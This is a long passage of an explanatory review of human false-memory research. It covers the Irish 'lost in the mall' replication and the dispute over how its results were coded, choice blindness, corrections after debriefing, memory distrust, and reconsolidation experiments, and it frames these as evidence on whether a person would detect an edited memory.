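| Hyman and others, 1995, second experiment | 51 | Spilling punch on a bride's parents, setting a parked car rolling, or a shop's sprinklers going off | None at the first interview, 17.6% at the second, 25.4% at the third |
| Porter and others, 1999 | 77 | A serious animal attack, getting lost, or an accident | 26% complete and 30% partial over three interviews |
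| Wade and others, 2002 | 20 | A hot air balloon ride, shown in a doctored photograph | 35% at the first interview, 50% at the third |
| Johnson and others, 2023 | 20 | A Viking ship ride, shown in a doctored photograph | 20% at the first interview, 40% at the third |
| Shaw and Porter, 2015 | 60 | A crime between the ages of 11 and 14, or a frightening or upsetting event | 70% of those given a crime, or 26% to 30% after recoding |

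Hyman's participants reported nothing at the first interview. Their later accounts are therefore unlikely to be just memories of a similar real event, because a real memory would more often have come to mind immediately. The events in his second experiment were also much rarer than getting lost.

Porter's team added pressure. When participants failed to recall the invented event, the interviewer urged them to try harder, guided them through imagining it, and told them to think about it every night. Over half developed at least a partial memory of it. As in the later Irish study, participants judged these false memories less vivid than their real ones and were less confident about them.

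In the balloon study, Wade and her co-authors pasted a real childhood photograph of each participant into a picture of a balloon and showed it alongside three genuine childhood photographs. By the third interview, some participants described the setting and how they had felt, although the picture showed neither. The Norwegian team led by Miriam Johnson found much the same with the Viking ship. Both experiments had only 20 participants, so one false memory more or less would change the rate by five percentage points. Garry and Wade compared photographs with written stories in 2005 and found that the stories produced more false memories, so a photograph isn't clearly a stronger suggestion than words.

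Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter's study produced by far the highest rate of false memories. Interviewers falsely told participants that in early adolescence they had committed a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon, and that the police had become involved. The interviewers used tactics known to elicit false confessions. They claimed to have information from the participant's parents, presented the crime as beyond dispute, left long silences, and had participants picture the scene. After three interviews, Shaw and Porter classified 70% of the participants who had been told they committed a crime as having a rich false memory of it. Participants had described the police officers and their own feelings at the time.

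Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) objected that Shaw and Porter had not separated false memories from false beliefs. A person might accept that they had stolen something, speculate about why, and picture it on request, all without remembering it. When they recoded the data with two established schemes, the false-memory rate fell to 30% under one and 26% under the other. Untrained readers of the accounts later also put the rate at roughly 30%. So the interviewers apparently convinced most of these participants that they had committed a crime, but gave fewer than a third a memory of it.

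The best general estimate comes from a 2017 mega-analysis by Alan Scoboria and colleagues, who pooled participants' memory reports from eight implantation studies and classified them by the same criteria. They rated 11% as robust false memories, 11% as full and 9% as partial, about 30% in total. Another 23% of participants accepted the suggestion to some degree without forming a memory. The replication's 35% is close to this total, but a smaller share of its false memories were full.

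### Plausible and implausible events

People form false memories more readily of events that could easily have happened to them. In a 1999 experiment, Kathy Pezdek and Danelle Hodge falsely suggested to children aged five to seven and nine to twelve that they had once been lost in a mall and had once received a rectal enema. Most of the children reported remembering neither, but those who accepted a suggestion were far more likely to remember getting lost than receiving an enema. Embarrassment may explain part of the gap, since a child who had come to remember an enema might prefer not to talk about it. In other experiments, telling adults that enemas were very common when they were children made them think it more likely that they had received one, but did not give them memories of it.

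Szojka and colleagues use the children's results to argue that laboratory rates are a poor guide to false allegations of abuse. Most children know from books and television what getting lost is like, and can easily build a scene around it. They have no such script for sexual abuse unless somebody has given them one.

This limit can shift because plausibility depends on what a person has been led to think is likely. A doctored photograph makes a balloon ride plausible to someone who has never heard their parents mention one. In 2009 Henry Otgaar and three co-authors reported that what young children were told about the frequency of UFO abductions affected their false memories of being abducted. The crimes in Shaw and Porter's study were not ordinary events in the participants' lives. Implausible suggestions seem to need more supporting evidence, but implausibility does not seem to rule out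 any particular event.

### The dispute over counting

Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people are less susceptible to false childhood memories than psychologists had claimed. They counted a memory as full only if the person had some recollective experience of the event, such as an image, and was confident that the experience was a true record. On average, implantation studies had produced some recollective experience in 47% of participants, but probably full memories in only 15%.

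They also showed that the studies had measured different things. Loftus and Pickrell's definition of a partial memory allowed speculation about how the event might have happened. Pezdek and her co-authors required specific details that the researchers had not suggested. A study by Stephen Lindsay and others required only that the participant appear to believe they were remembering. Participants' own wording can also mislead. In one experiment, two-thirds of participants seemed to claim a memory of film footage of the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, though no such footage exists. More detailed questions showed that 80% of these claims were beliefs without any recollection.

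Otgaar, Merckelbach and colleagues (2016) replied in *The Potential for False Memories is Bigger* that Brewin and Andrews had included studies selectively and so underestimated how readily people form false memories. Neither side could settle the dispute while the records of what participants said stayed in the researchers' files.

That changed when Murphy and her colleagues published their transcripts. In 2024 Andrews and Brewin recoded the accounts of the 43 people who had been coded as having false memories. They divided the story into six core details: being about five, being lost for an extended time, crying, being in the suggested shopping place, getting help from an older woman, and rejoining the family. For each detail, they recorded whether the participant recalled it explicitly, recalled it differently, was uncertain about it, could not recall it, or did not mention it.

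On average, the 43 people explicitly recalled 1.47 of the six details. Those with full memories recalled 2.70 and those with partial memories 1.09. Nobody recalled more than four, and 30% recalled none, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025). In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin report that 20% of the people with full memories and 60% of those with partial memories did not explicitly remember being lost, the most important detail. So about 21 people, or 17% of the sample, explicitly remembered being lost.

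Half of the 43 had also described a real experience that resembled the story, such as getting lost somewhere else. They generally distinguished it from the suggested event. One said that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence" but didn't really remember the suggested occasion. Such a person may have no false memory. Andrews and Brewin then tightened the criteria in steps, excluding people with possibly true experiences, requiring a minimum of core details, and taking participants' own judgements into account. Five people remained, 4% of the sample.

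#### One account under three definitions

Murphy and her colleagues print an excerpt from one participant's second interview that shows why the counts diverge. At the first interview, this person had remembered nothing about getting lost in the Market Cross shopping centre. Now they felt they remembered running down the stairs into the clothes shop Penneys and realising that their mother wasn't there. In this memory, an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt told them it was okay. They found it odd to have remembered that detail. They described having "like photos, like snapshots of it in my head". They did not think they had been upset, could not remember being reunited with their mother, and had no idea how old they had been.

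This account probably counts under the definition that gave 35%, because the person remembers parts of the event and a partial memory requires nothing more.

The 14% figure depends on each participant's answer to one question, whether they remembered the event. Murphy and colleagues don't report this participant's answer or how they coded the account, and the excerpt fits either a yes or a no. Somebody who "can envision" the scene might well say yes, but this person also said it was strange that none of it had been there the time before, and might have concluded that they were only imagining it.

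Andrews and Brewin's list is harder to satisfy. The account includes the old woman, the shopping place and the missing mother, but not the crying, the reunion or the age. That is at most three of the six details, which is more than the average for a full memory in this study. But the person introduces almost everything with "I feel like", so a strict coder could mark all three details as uncertain. The person would then not be counted and could not be among the five.

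The list also gives no credit for the navy skirt. The template for the story mentions only an elderly lady, so the participant probably made up the skirt. A detail that nobody suggested is better evidence of a false recollection than one the participant could have repeated from the booklet. Counting how much of the suggested story participants repeat therefore partly measures how well they remember the booklet.

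#### The replies

Murphy and Ciara Greene made a related criticism in their 2025 reply, which Drouin and colleagues summarise. They object that Andrews and Brewin's six details were arbitrary and weighted equally, so a participant got as much credit for naming the location as for remembering being lost. None of the participants with a full memory mentioned being five, presumably because people don't usually state their age when they describe a childhood event. Including a detail that nobody mentions lowers everyone's score. Murphy and Greene also think counting details doesn't measure how rich an account is or how clear the memory seemed to the person. They doubt that any single false memory rate exists, and argue that even 4% would matter in law.

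Wade, Loftus and three others responded in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that because people reconstruct memories, an account of a false event should contain pieces of real ones, along with general knowledge and speculation. Someone who once got lost on a beach may well draw on that fear in a false memory of getting lost in a shop. On this view, Andrews and Brewin excluded the material that false memories are made from.

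That is a good objection to excluding everyone who mentioned a similar real event, but it doesn't justify the 35% figure. An account should count as a false memory if the participant has merged the real event with the suggested one, but not if they say the two are different. Coders have to judge this from each transcript, and they don't do so very consistently. Szojka and colleagues point out that agreement between coders was as low as 0.60 in the replication and 0.49 in the recoding, while researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8. They doubt that another team using either coding guide would reproduce its results. They also ask whether it is meaningful to say that someone has a false memory of an event they don't think they remember.

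The two sides also disagree about whether laboratory studies underestimate the problem. Murphy and Greene call their method light because it consists of a few short conversations, whereas a therapist or relative may discuss an invented event with someone for months. Szojka and colleagues reply that few people outside a laboratory encounter a complete story, a trusted witness and repeated demands to remember together, and that victims of abuse have strong reasons to keep silent even about real events. Both arguments concern particular settings and don't change the results for the 123 people in Ireland.

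### Which count matters for an edit

For a memory edit meant to change what someone believes, the relevant figure is the 66% who remembered the event or believed it had happened. The researchers' own coding is a poor measure of this because it leaves out about 45 people who believed they had got lost but gave no sign of remembering it. In a 2015 study by Daniel Bernstein and others, believing they had had a good or bad childhood experience with a food was enough to change what people intended to eat, whether or not they remembered it.

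The 66% figure is an imperfect measure of the procedure's effect. The replication had no comparison group that received no suggestion, and many people would agree that they probably got lost in a shop at some point. Participants who said they remembered the event weren't asked whether they believed in it, so the 17 may include a few nonbelieved memories. Accepting a parent's account of something that happened when you were five is also usually sensible, and doesn't show that your memory has failed. Without that apparent testimony, suggestion changes belief much less. Brewin and Andrews found that when researchers only had people imagine an event, or gave them generic feedback that it had probably happened to them, people became slightly more inclined to believe in it but still thought it unlikely.

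The lower figures are the relevant ones for an edit meant to make someone recollect an event. The best starting point is the 14% who said they remembered, because they were reporting their own experience. Removing the three who may have had a real memory leaves about 11%. The 4% is closer to a lower limit, since it excludes people who had once had a similar experience or who left out details that few people would mention. The 35% is too high, because most of the people it includes denied remembering the event. Even those who claimed to remember it rated their willingness to testify about it in court at only 5.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.2 for their true memories.

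All of these figures measure how often suggestion succeeds, not how often people detect a false memory they already have. Of the 106 people who did not say they remembered getting lost, 64 still believed it had happened. Only 42 of the 123 neither remembered the event nor believed in it, and some of them may only have failed to form an image of it, without suspecting that the story was invented.

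## Whether misled people notice, and when

None of the 123 people in the Irish mall replication told the researchers that they suspected an attempt to plant a false memory, and none claimed afterwards to have guessed the study's purpose. This is the closest Murphy and colleagues came to measuring whether people notice unprompted, but it is a weak measure because the interviewers deliberately avoided questions that might arouse suspicion. Participants with doubts had to volunteer them to a friendly stranger, about a story that supposedly came from their own family.

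Some participants probably kept their doubts to themselves. Three days after the second interview, Greene and colleagues, from the same team, asked participants whether they had gone along with the interviewer by saying things they knew or suspected were untrue. Of the 101 who completed the survey, 5% answered "definitely yes" and 12% "probably yes". By then they knew that the mall story was invented, and some may have claimed they had played along rather than admit that it had fooled them, but this is unlikely to explain all of these answers.

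People can doubt a story without suspecting that someone made it up. Of the 42 people who neither remembered getting lost nor believed it had happened, none suggested to the interviewer that the story might have been made up. During the study, one participant mentioned it to their mother, who replied that the family had talked about all the events. The participant was confused, because two of the events meant nothing to them, but didn't ask any more. Forgetting is an obvious innocent explanation for an unfamiliar childhood story.

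### Mismatches with an earlier record

A stricter test compares people's memories with their own earlier statements. On the morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had 106 students write down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, 44 of them answered the same questions again, and the researchers scored each new account from 0 to 7 for agreement with the old one. The average score was 2.95, with eleven people scoring 0 and only three scoring 7, but the group's average confidence was about 4.2 out of 5. Only a quarter remembered filling in the earlier questionnaire.

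Some months later, Neisser and Harsch interviewed 40 of these students, gave them hints, and finally showed them what they had written in 1986. The students whose accounts had changed had gone for years without noticing. They learned from their own handwriting that they were wrong, but none of them recovered the original memory. The changes came from ordinary forgetting and retelling, without any tampering by an experimenter.

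Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin questioned 54 students the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again up to 32 weeks later. The students' accounts of hearing the news became inconsistent about as fast as their accounts of an everyday event, but they still thought their memory of the attacks was vivid and accurate. William Hirst and colleagues followed a much larger group for ten years. People tended to correct their errors about the attacks themselves, which the news media kept describing, but to repeat their errors about how they had heard the news. Their confidence stayed high throughout.

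People can fail to notice that a choice they made seconds earlier has been switched. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately on about 13% of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a swap on them.

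Hall, Johansson and their colleagues later found similar rates outside the laboratory. Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled the one they had rejected, believing it was their choice. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When the team secretly altered people's answers on a political survey before the 2010 Swedish election, people detected no more than 22% of the changes.

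These experiments are about preferences, and someone who barely attended to a face has little to compare the photograph with. In 2016 Kevin Cochran, Rachel Greenspan and two co-authors applied the method to memory. People watched a slideshow of a crime and then either answered questions about its details or picked the culprit from a line-up. The researchers later showed them their own answers with some changed. Most people didn't notice, and in a later test their memories had shifted towards the altered answers. The researchers call this memory blindness.

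Participants did better in a related experiment about their own lives. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) first asked 294 people whether various childhood events had happened to them. In a second session, they told each person that they had confirmed five of the events, one of which they had not actually confirmed. Afterwards, 15% believed that this event had happened and another 3.4% reported a memory of it, so more than 80% resisted a false claim about what they had said. They may have done better because they could check the event against what else they knew about their childhood. But a person could reject the event without noticing that the researchers had lied, for example by assuming that they had ticked the wrong box. In earlier studies using this method, which Bücken and colleagues review, about 30% of participants accepted the event.

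### False memories outside the laboratory

In ordinary life, people do come to doubt some of their memories, though often only after many years. In two online experiments, Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022, *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*) asked 760 people whether there was an event they still remembered but no longer believed had happened, and 28% in the first and 26% in the second said yes. One person remembered geese chasing them at their eighth birthday party, but suspected that the scene came from a television programme. On average, people had believed these memories for about nine years in the first experiment and seven in the second before they stopped believing them.

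That delay covers only false memories that people eventually recognised. Those they still believe can't appear in the survey, so the typical false memory probably lasts longer. People also rarely reach the right conclusion by introspection alone. Another man told the researchers that he vividly remembered a piece of metal flying into his eye during home renovations, and doctors saying they couldn't remove it. Years later, a different doctor examined the eye, and he learned that this had never happened. When Alan Scoboria and two colleagues asked people in 2015 why they had stopped believing in a vivid memory, the most common reason was what other people had told them.

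### Picking out the false event after a hint

When asked at the end of the mall replication to pick the fake story out of four, 85% of participants chose the mall story. In the 1995 study, 19 of the 24 students (79%) did. Random guessing would give 25%.

Most of these people had no false memory to detect. They could find the invented event by ruling out the events they remembered, and the true ones were often family stories that they had heard many times. Suppose that someone has no memory of getting lost and remembers each of the three true events with a probability of 75%, which is how often participants said they remembered them. If they choose at random among the events they don't remember, they pick the mall story 68% of the time:

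| True events remembered | How often this happens | Chance of choosing the mall story |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 42% | 100% |
| Two | 42% | 50% |
| One | 14% | 33% |
| None | 2% | 25% |

The researchers' own coding put recall of the true events at 87%, which gives 82% by the same calculation. The calculation assumes that remembering one event doesn't affect the chance of remembering another, which is probably not exactly true. But elimination alone could account for most of the 85%, so the score doesn't show that people can recognise a false memory by examining it.

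The researchers had coded 43 of the 123 people as having a full or partial false memory. Murphy and colleagues write that many people with a false memory identified the mall story as the false one, but they don't give the number. Overall, 85% of the 123 people chose correctly, so 18 or 19 chose a true event instead. Even if all of those were among the 43, the other 24 or 25 must have chosen correctly. At least 56% of the people coded as having a false memory therefore identified the mall story, and the share could be as high as 100%.

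Of those 43 people, 26 had already told the interviewer that they didn't remember getting lost, so it would not be surprising if many of them chose the mall story as the false one. The 17 who said they did remember it are a better test, but all of them could be among the 18 or 19 people who answered wrongly, so the totals don't show that any of the 17 identified the false story. The original study shows only that at least one of the six students with a false memory identified it, since five students chose wrongly. The Irish team has made its data public, so a recount could give exact figures for its study.

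### How false memories differ from true ones

Someone who seems to remember all four events can still look for the one that feels weakest, and the false mall memories were fairly easy to find this way. In the initial survey, the 18 people who reported a false memory wrote an average of 44 words about it and 83 about a true event. By the second interview, people coded as having a false memory rated it lower than their true memories on every quality the researchers asked about.

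| Rating from 1 to 10 | False memory | True memories |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to bring to mind | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Brings up a feeling, thought or image | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Reminds the person of other events | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Involves sound | 2.7 | 3.4 |

False memories averaged 3.2 for clarity and true ones 6.1, a difference about as large as the gap in ease. If the ratings follow bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, a person who doubted every memory with a clarity below 4.7 would doubt about 85% of the false memories and about 18% of the true ones. The second figure is probably too low, because averaging each person's three true events hides some of the variation between them. A true memory that nobody had talked about for years might also look much like the invented one.

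This difference may apply only to memories that people built from a few sentences over two or three weeks. Greene and colleagues found that participants who said they remembered the mall event rated it higher on clarity, sound and ease than participants who did not. Some false memories are therefore richer than others, and a person comparing clarity would tend to miss the richest ones. Someone who wrote directly to the memory trace might be able to make false memories richer still.

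#### What other people can tell

Outsiders are no better at catching the error. Murphy and colleagues showed extracts from the second interviews to 1,006 people in Ireland, who acted as mock jurors. Each juror read one participant's account of a true event and another participant's account of the mall event, without any warning that a memory might be false. When the speaker had told the researchers that they remembered getting lost, 70% of jurors believed it had happened. When the speaker had told the researchers that they neither remembered nor believed it, 58% still believed it had happened.

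Jurors also judged whether the speaker was describing something they remembered. They said yes in 39% of cases, though only 12% of the speakers had claimed a memory. Jurors agreed with the speakers' own answers about 70% of the time, which the researchers call moderate agreement, but answering "no" every time would have produced 88% agreement.

These jurors had no reason to doubt an ordinary story about a child in a shop, and the published comparison covers only the invented event. It therefore shows that people readily believe such accounts, but not how well they separate true from false ones. Julia Shaw tested that in 2020, using accounts from her and Stephen Porter's study of invented crimes, and observers struggled to tell the false memories from the true ones. People who have a false memory can at least judge how clear it is and how hard it is to recall, but observers have only the words.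 Murphy's jurors rated even the accounts that speakers claimed to remember at only 39 out of 100 for clarity, yet mostly believed them.

### Giving a memory up after a correction

After participants guessed which event was fake, the interviewer told them that the researchers had made up the mall story, explained why, and described how memory can go wrong. The interviewer also explained that people can remember an event without believing it happened, then asked about memory and belief separately. Greene and colleagues report these answers and those from a survey three days later.

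| When | Said they remembered getting lost | Believed they had got lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 17 of 123 (14%) | 64 of 123 (52%) |
| Straight after it | 13 of 118 (11%) | 8 of 118 (7%) |
| Three days later | 6 of 101 (6%) | 8 of 101 (8%) |

Belief collapsed at once, while memory faded over the next few days. The fall in belief may be larger than the table suggests, because before the correction the interviewers asked about belief only if the participant had no memory of the event. Memory may have taken longer to fade because participants needed time to reconsider, or because they were reluctant to disown a scene they had described to the same person minutes earlier. Some may have spoken to their relative in the meantime. The later survey came from a researcher who had not interviewed them, which should have reduced the pressure to be consistent.

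Nine of the 13 people who still remembered the event straight after the correction had nonbelieved memories, meaning that they remembered it but did not believe it had happened. So did four of the six who remembered it three days later. The other two of those six seemed to think they had got lost on a different occasion, which may well be true. Of the eight people who still believed in the event straight after the correction, four thought their relative had made a mistake. Three gave other reasons, mostly that the story was plausible, and one of them said it was "the type of thing that would have happened". The eighth later explained that she had got lost another time. One participant said that after so much time spent on the story, it had come to feel like a real memory.

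Greene and colleagues' study doesn't show that richer false memories are harder to retract, although they conclude that it does. People who still reported the memory after the correction had rated it more highly than people who did not, but most of the comparison group had never had a false memory. The 17 people who remembered the event before the correction gave it an average of 4.42 across six ratings of richness, and the 13 who remembered it afterwards had given it 3.86. If the richest memories had been the hardest to remove, the second average should have been higher. The groups are very small, so richness may still matter.

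Other corrections have been less successful. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) describes a 2013 study in which Henry Otgaar and colleagues falsely suggested to participants that they had taken a hot air balloon ride as children. After the researchers explained the deception, over half of those with a false memory retracted it. Another 38% stopped believing in the ride but kept the memory, and one person kept both. In an earlier study by Otgaar's group, nearly 40% of schoolchildren still strongly endorsed a false memory after the correction, either of choking on a sweet or of being abducted by a UFO.

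Details planted in a memory of a real event can also outlast a correction that doesn't say which details were false. Greenspan and Loftus showed people a video of a theft and used leading questions to suggest that a grey jacket was red and that the thief had taken a camera instead of a wallet. After a typical explanation at the end of the study, some people still reported the false details a week later. A fuller explanation removed the effect when it named the false details.

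Corrections about false news seem to help more widely. *Fool me twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) compared 474 new recruits with 630 people who had learned six months earlier that some of the political stories they had read were invented. The returning group was less likely to report false memories, even of invented stories they hadn't seen before, and recalled true events they had seen before more often than new ones. In *Debriefing works*, a later study by two members of the Irish team, the rate of false memories for each invented story fell from 12% to 7.25% after a correction, and the rate for new stories also fell. Participants may have learned to examine their memories more carefully, or may only have become more reluctant to say they remember a news story.

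#### Warnings that don't identify the false memory

Correcting a false memory requires someone who knows the truth. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) tried to reverse false memories without such a person. They interviewed 52 people (according to the magazine Inverse) three times about two true childhood events and two plausible events that had not happened. Some interviewers only built rapport and said that the stories came from the participants' parents, and 27% of their participants developed false memories. Other interviewers also guided participants through imagining the scene, praised any details they offered and urged them to try harder, and 56% of their participants developed false memories.

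The interviewers then told participants that what feels like a memory can come from somewhere else, such as a photograph or a family story. Later, a new interviewer explained that being interviewed about the past can itself create false memories. False-memory rates fell to about 15% and 25%, close to their levels at the first interview, while memories of true events declined much less. Nobody had yet told the participants which events were false.

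Belief in the false event was more persistent than memory of it. According to Greene and colleagues, about 60% of the participants who had faced the strongest pressure still accepted the false event after the warnings. A year after the researchers had explained the whole deception, only 5% of participants had a false memory, but about a quarter still either remembered the event or accepted that it had happened. Some of that quarter may have been remembering real events that their parents had forgotten. The one-year result reflects a full correction as well as the passage of time, so it doesn't show how long the effect of general warnings lasts.

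A larger experiment found no benefit from general training. Bücken and colleagues randomly assigned participants to either a training session on where memories come from or an unrelated task, then tried again to convince them that they had confirmed an event they had not. Among the 137 participants with training, 28 believed the event had happened and another seven remembered it, compared with 31 and four of the 139 without training. About 25% of each group accepted the suggestion, more than in the previous session.

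Oeberst and colleagues relied on pressure from an interviewer, which a warning gives people permission to resist. Bücken and colleagues told people that they themselves had reported the event, and a warning about outside influences gives people no reason to doubt their own word. Their experiment also had a control group, so it better tests whether the training itself has any effect. Their result is more relevant to a mind trying to detect an edit that seems to come from within.

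Training has helped people answer slightly more questions about altered details correctly. Bücken and colleagues describe two experiments by Spearing and colleagues in which some people watched a video about memory errors and others watched one about musical instruments. The people who watched the memory video answered about 64% of the questions on misleading details correctly in one experiment, compared with 59% for the other group. In the other experiment, the figures were about 62% and 56%.

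#### Memories without belief

Greene and colleagues think it very unlikely that people would harm themselves by acting on a memory they no longer believe. Burnell's results are less reassuring. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their nonbelieved memories about as helpful in guiding their thinking, sense of self and relationships as other people rated memories they did believe (3.06 against 3.18). The harm ratings were also similar (2.49 against 2.18, a difference that could be due to chance).

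One reason may be that people seldom give up a belief entirely. In the first experiment, people rated these memories 4.5 on average, slightly towards real on a scale from 1 (completely imaginary) to 7 (completely real). The more they still believed a memory, the more benefit they tended to see in it. In a second experiment, people were told to name an event that they knew had not happened at all. The average fell to 3.8, but there was still no sign that the memories were less harmful than believed ones. People may misjudge how their memories affect them, but a retraction evidently doesn't return a person to where they were before the memory.

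### Searching for an edit among many memories

An interviewer who says that one of four events is false narrows the search to those four. A person who gets no hint has to examine all of their memories, and may wrongly suspect many true ones. Suppose a person has 1,000 memories, one of which has been edited, and checks each one with a method that flags 85% of edited memories and 5% of true ones. The check would probably flag the edited memory, but it would also flag about 50 true ones. These rates are illustrative, and none of the experiments above measures them.

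On average, the check will flag 0.85 edited memories and about 50 of the 999 true ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged memories are edited. The results are very different if edits are more common or if someone narrows the search.

| Memories to check | Edited | Share of suspected memories that are edited |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15% |
| 4, after a hint that one is false | 1 | 85% |

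The person's insight into their memories is the same in every row, so success at prompted identification is weak evidence that the same people could find an edit on their own. The 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. A person who suspected every memory with a clarity below 4.7, as in the mall example, would wrongly flag at least 18% of true memories, and only about one in 200 suspected memories would be the edited one.

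If someone edits ten of a person's memories, and each edit has a one-in-five chance of arousing suspicion, the person will probably suspect at least one. But they would have about 50 unfounded suspicions along with the two or so justified ones, and no way of knowing which to act on. A single edit would make up more than half of the flagged memories only if the check raised a false alarm for fewer than one in every 1,000 true memories.

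Repeating the check could solve this if the errors in each attempt were independent. Checking the 51 suspected memories a second time, with the same error rates, would raise the share of edited memories among those still suspected to about 22%, and a third check would raise it to 83%. But asking oneself again whether a memory feels clear is not an independent check, because a true memory that was faint the first time will still be faint. A diary, a photograph or another person's account is much closer to independent, as long as nobody has altered it.

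### The cost of general distrust

Some evidence suggests that responding to the risk of editing by doubting everything could damage true memories. Bücken and colleagues describe the tainted truth effect, in which people warned about misinformation they never received become less accurate than people who got no warning. Malwina Szpitalak's team found this effect in one experiment that used a warning, but not in a second that used training instead. Neither Oeberst's nor Spearing's team found that their methods harmed true memories.

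Checking can also reduce the confidence it is meant to restore. In 2003 Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had people repeatedly check a virtual gas stove. The participants remembered the last check as accurately as a comparison group did, but their memories were less vivid and detailed, and they trusted those memories less. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder who repeatedly check the stove or the front door often report the same kind of doubt.

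Memory distrust is deep doubt about one's own memory, either as a lasting trait or as a state that a situation brings on. Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, review evidence that people with memory distrust rely more on outside cues, which could make them easier to mislead. Their example is Paul Ingram, an American who confessed to sexually abusing his daughters. He accepted that his daughters would not lie, and became convinced that he might have repressed his memories of the abuse. He therefore disregarded his lack of any memory of it, which was good evidence that he was innocent. At first he confessed without giving any details, but after picturing scenes that detectives suggested, he supplied details of crimes that had not happened.

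In the experiments that Dudek and Polczyk review, people who distrusted their memories were more prone to accept misinformation and to make false confessions. This evidence comes mostly from comparing different people, so it can't show that distrust was the cause. Dudek and Polczyk then tested the idea directly. They had 279 people rate how sure they were that various childhood events had happened, imagine three of the events, and rate them all again. Imagining an event usually makes people more confident that it happened. The researchers led half of the participants to distrust their memories, and gave some of them cues to help separate imagined events from real ones. Neither lasting nor induced memory distrust made people more susceptible to the effect of imagining, so the danger may depend on someone, like Ingram's detectives, supplying an account of what happened.

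## Whether recalling a memory lets it be rewritten

Suggestion often leaves the original memory in place. According to reconsolidation theory, though, recalling a memory opens the trace itself to change for the hours it takes the brain to store it again. Events during that time could strengthen the memory, weaken it or become part of it.

If reconsolidation theory is right, recalling a memory to check it also exposes it to change. But most of the supporting evidence comes from animals, and other researchers have mostly failed to replicate the best-known human experiments.

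### The three-day experiment

In 1968 Misanin, Miller and Lewis taught animals that a burst of white noise came before a foot shock, then passed an electric current through their brains. According to the review *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings*, the current disrupted the fear memory when given right after learning. A day later it had no effect unless the researchers first played the noise again.

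Interest revived in 2000, when Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux ran a more precise experiment, summarised in *Reconsolidation of episodic memories* (Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues, 2007). On the first day, rats learned that a tone came before a foot shock. On the second, half of them heard the tone again and froze, which showed that they remembered. The researchers then injected the rats' amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with either a drug that stops cells making new proteins or an inactive fluid. On the third day, rats that had heard the tone again and received the drug froze less than rats that had heard it again and received the fluid, and less than rats that had received the drug without hearing the tone again.

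Neither the tone nor the drug was enough on its own. Nader's team concluded that the tone had made the memory unstable and that the rats needed new proteins to store it again. Later researchers have kept the three-day plan and varied the intervention. A full version has four groups, and the theory predicts a different result for only one of them:

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Predicted memory on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
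| Learn | Reminder, then the intervention within minutes | Changed |
| Learn | Intervention only | Intact |
| Learn | Reminder only | Intact |
| Learn | Reminder, then the intervention at least six hours later | Intact |

The second group shows that the intervention does no general harm, and the third shows the same for the reminder. The fourth tests whether the period of instability ends, which the theory requires. Many human studies include only some of these groups.

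The animal evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Published studies of fear memories in rats and mice report hardly any failures, but Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2020), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, found evidence of publication bias, so some negative results have probably gone unpublished. Belgian researchers later gave rats four different drugs after a reminder, including anisomycin, which Nader's team used. None caused amnesia, although the drugs had their usual other effects on the rats.

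Researchers can't repeat Nader's experiment on people because doses of anisomycin large enough to cause amnesia would be severely toxic, according to *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*. Instead, they mostly either give people propranolol or have them learn something new straight after the reminder. Propranolol, a common heart drug, interferes with a signalling pathway that helps cells make proteins, and is safe at the doses that caused amnesia in rats. It is much less clear how new learning would disrupt the storage of an old memory.

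### A finger-tapping skill

*Dissociable stages of human memory consolidation and reconsolidation* (Walker, Brakefield and colleagues, 2003) reports the experiment that researchers most often cite as proof of reconsolidation in people. Participants practised tapping a five-digit sequence, such as 4-1-3-2-4, on a keyboard. The next day, 16 of them briefly tapped it again and then learned a second sequence. On the third day, this group's accuracy on the first sequence was about 57% lower than the day before, though they were only about 2% slower. People who learned the second sequence without first repeating the original improved on the original, and so did people who repeated it but learned nothing new.

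In *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) put four new groups of 16 people through the procedure that had produced the drop. They used the original researchers' own software for one group, and made the task harder for two others so that error rates would match the original ones. On average, accuracy fell by less than 1% and speed rose by about 4%. Judging by the spread of the individual scores, the true change in accuracy was probably between a 3% fall and a 3% rise. Even a much weaker version of the original effect is therefore unlikely.

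The team then ran three experiments closer to everyday memory, in which 48 people memorised a string of ten digits or ten letters. The next day, 32 of them recalled the string, studied it twice more and learned a new one. The other 16 learned the new string without a reminder. On the third day, everyone tried to recall the first string, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original. The reminded people averaged 0.64 and the others 0.49. The theory predicts the opposite. The difference could be due to chance, and the reminded people had studied the string more, so the result doesn't show that recalling a memory protects it.

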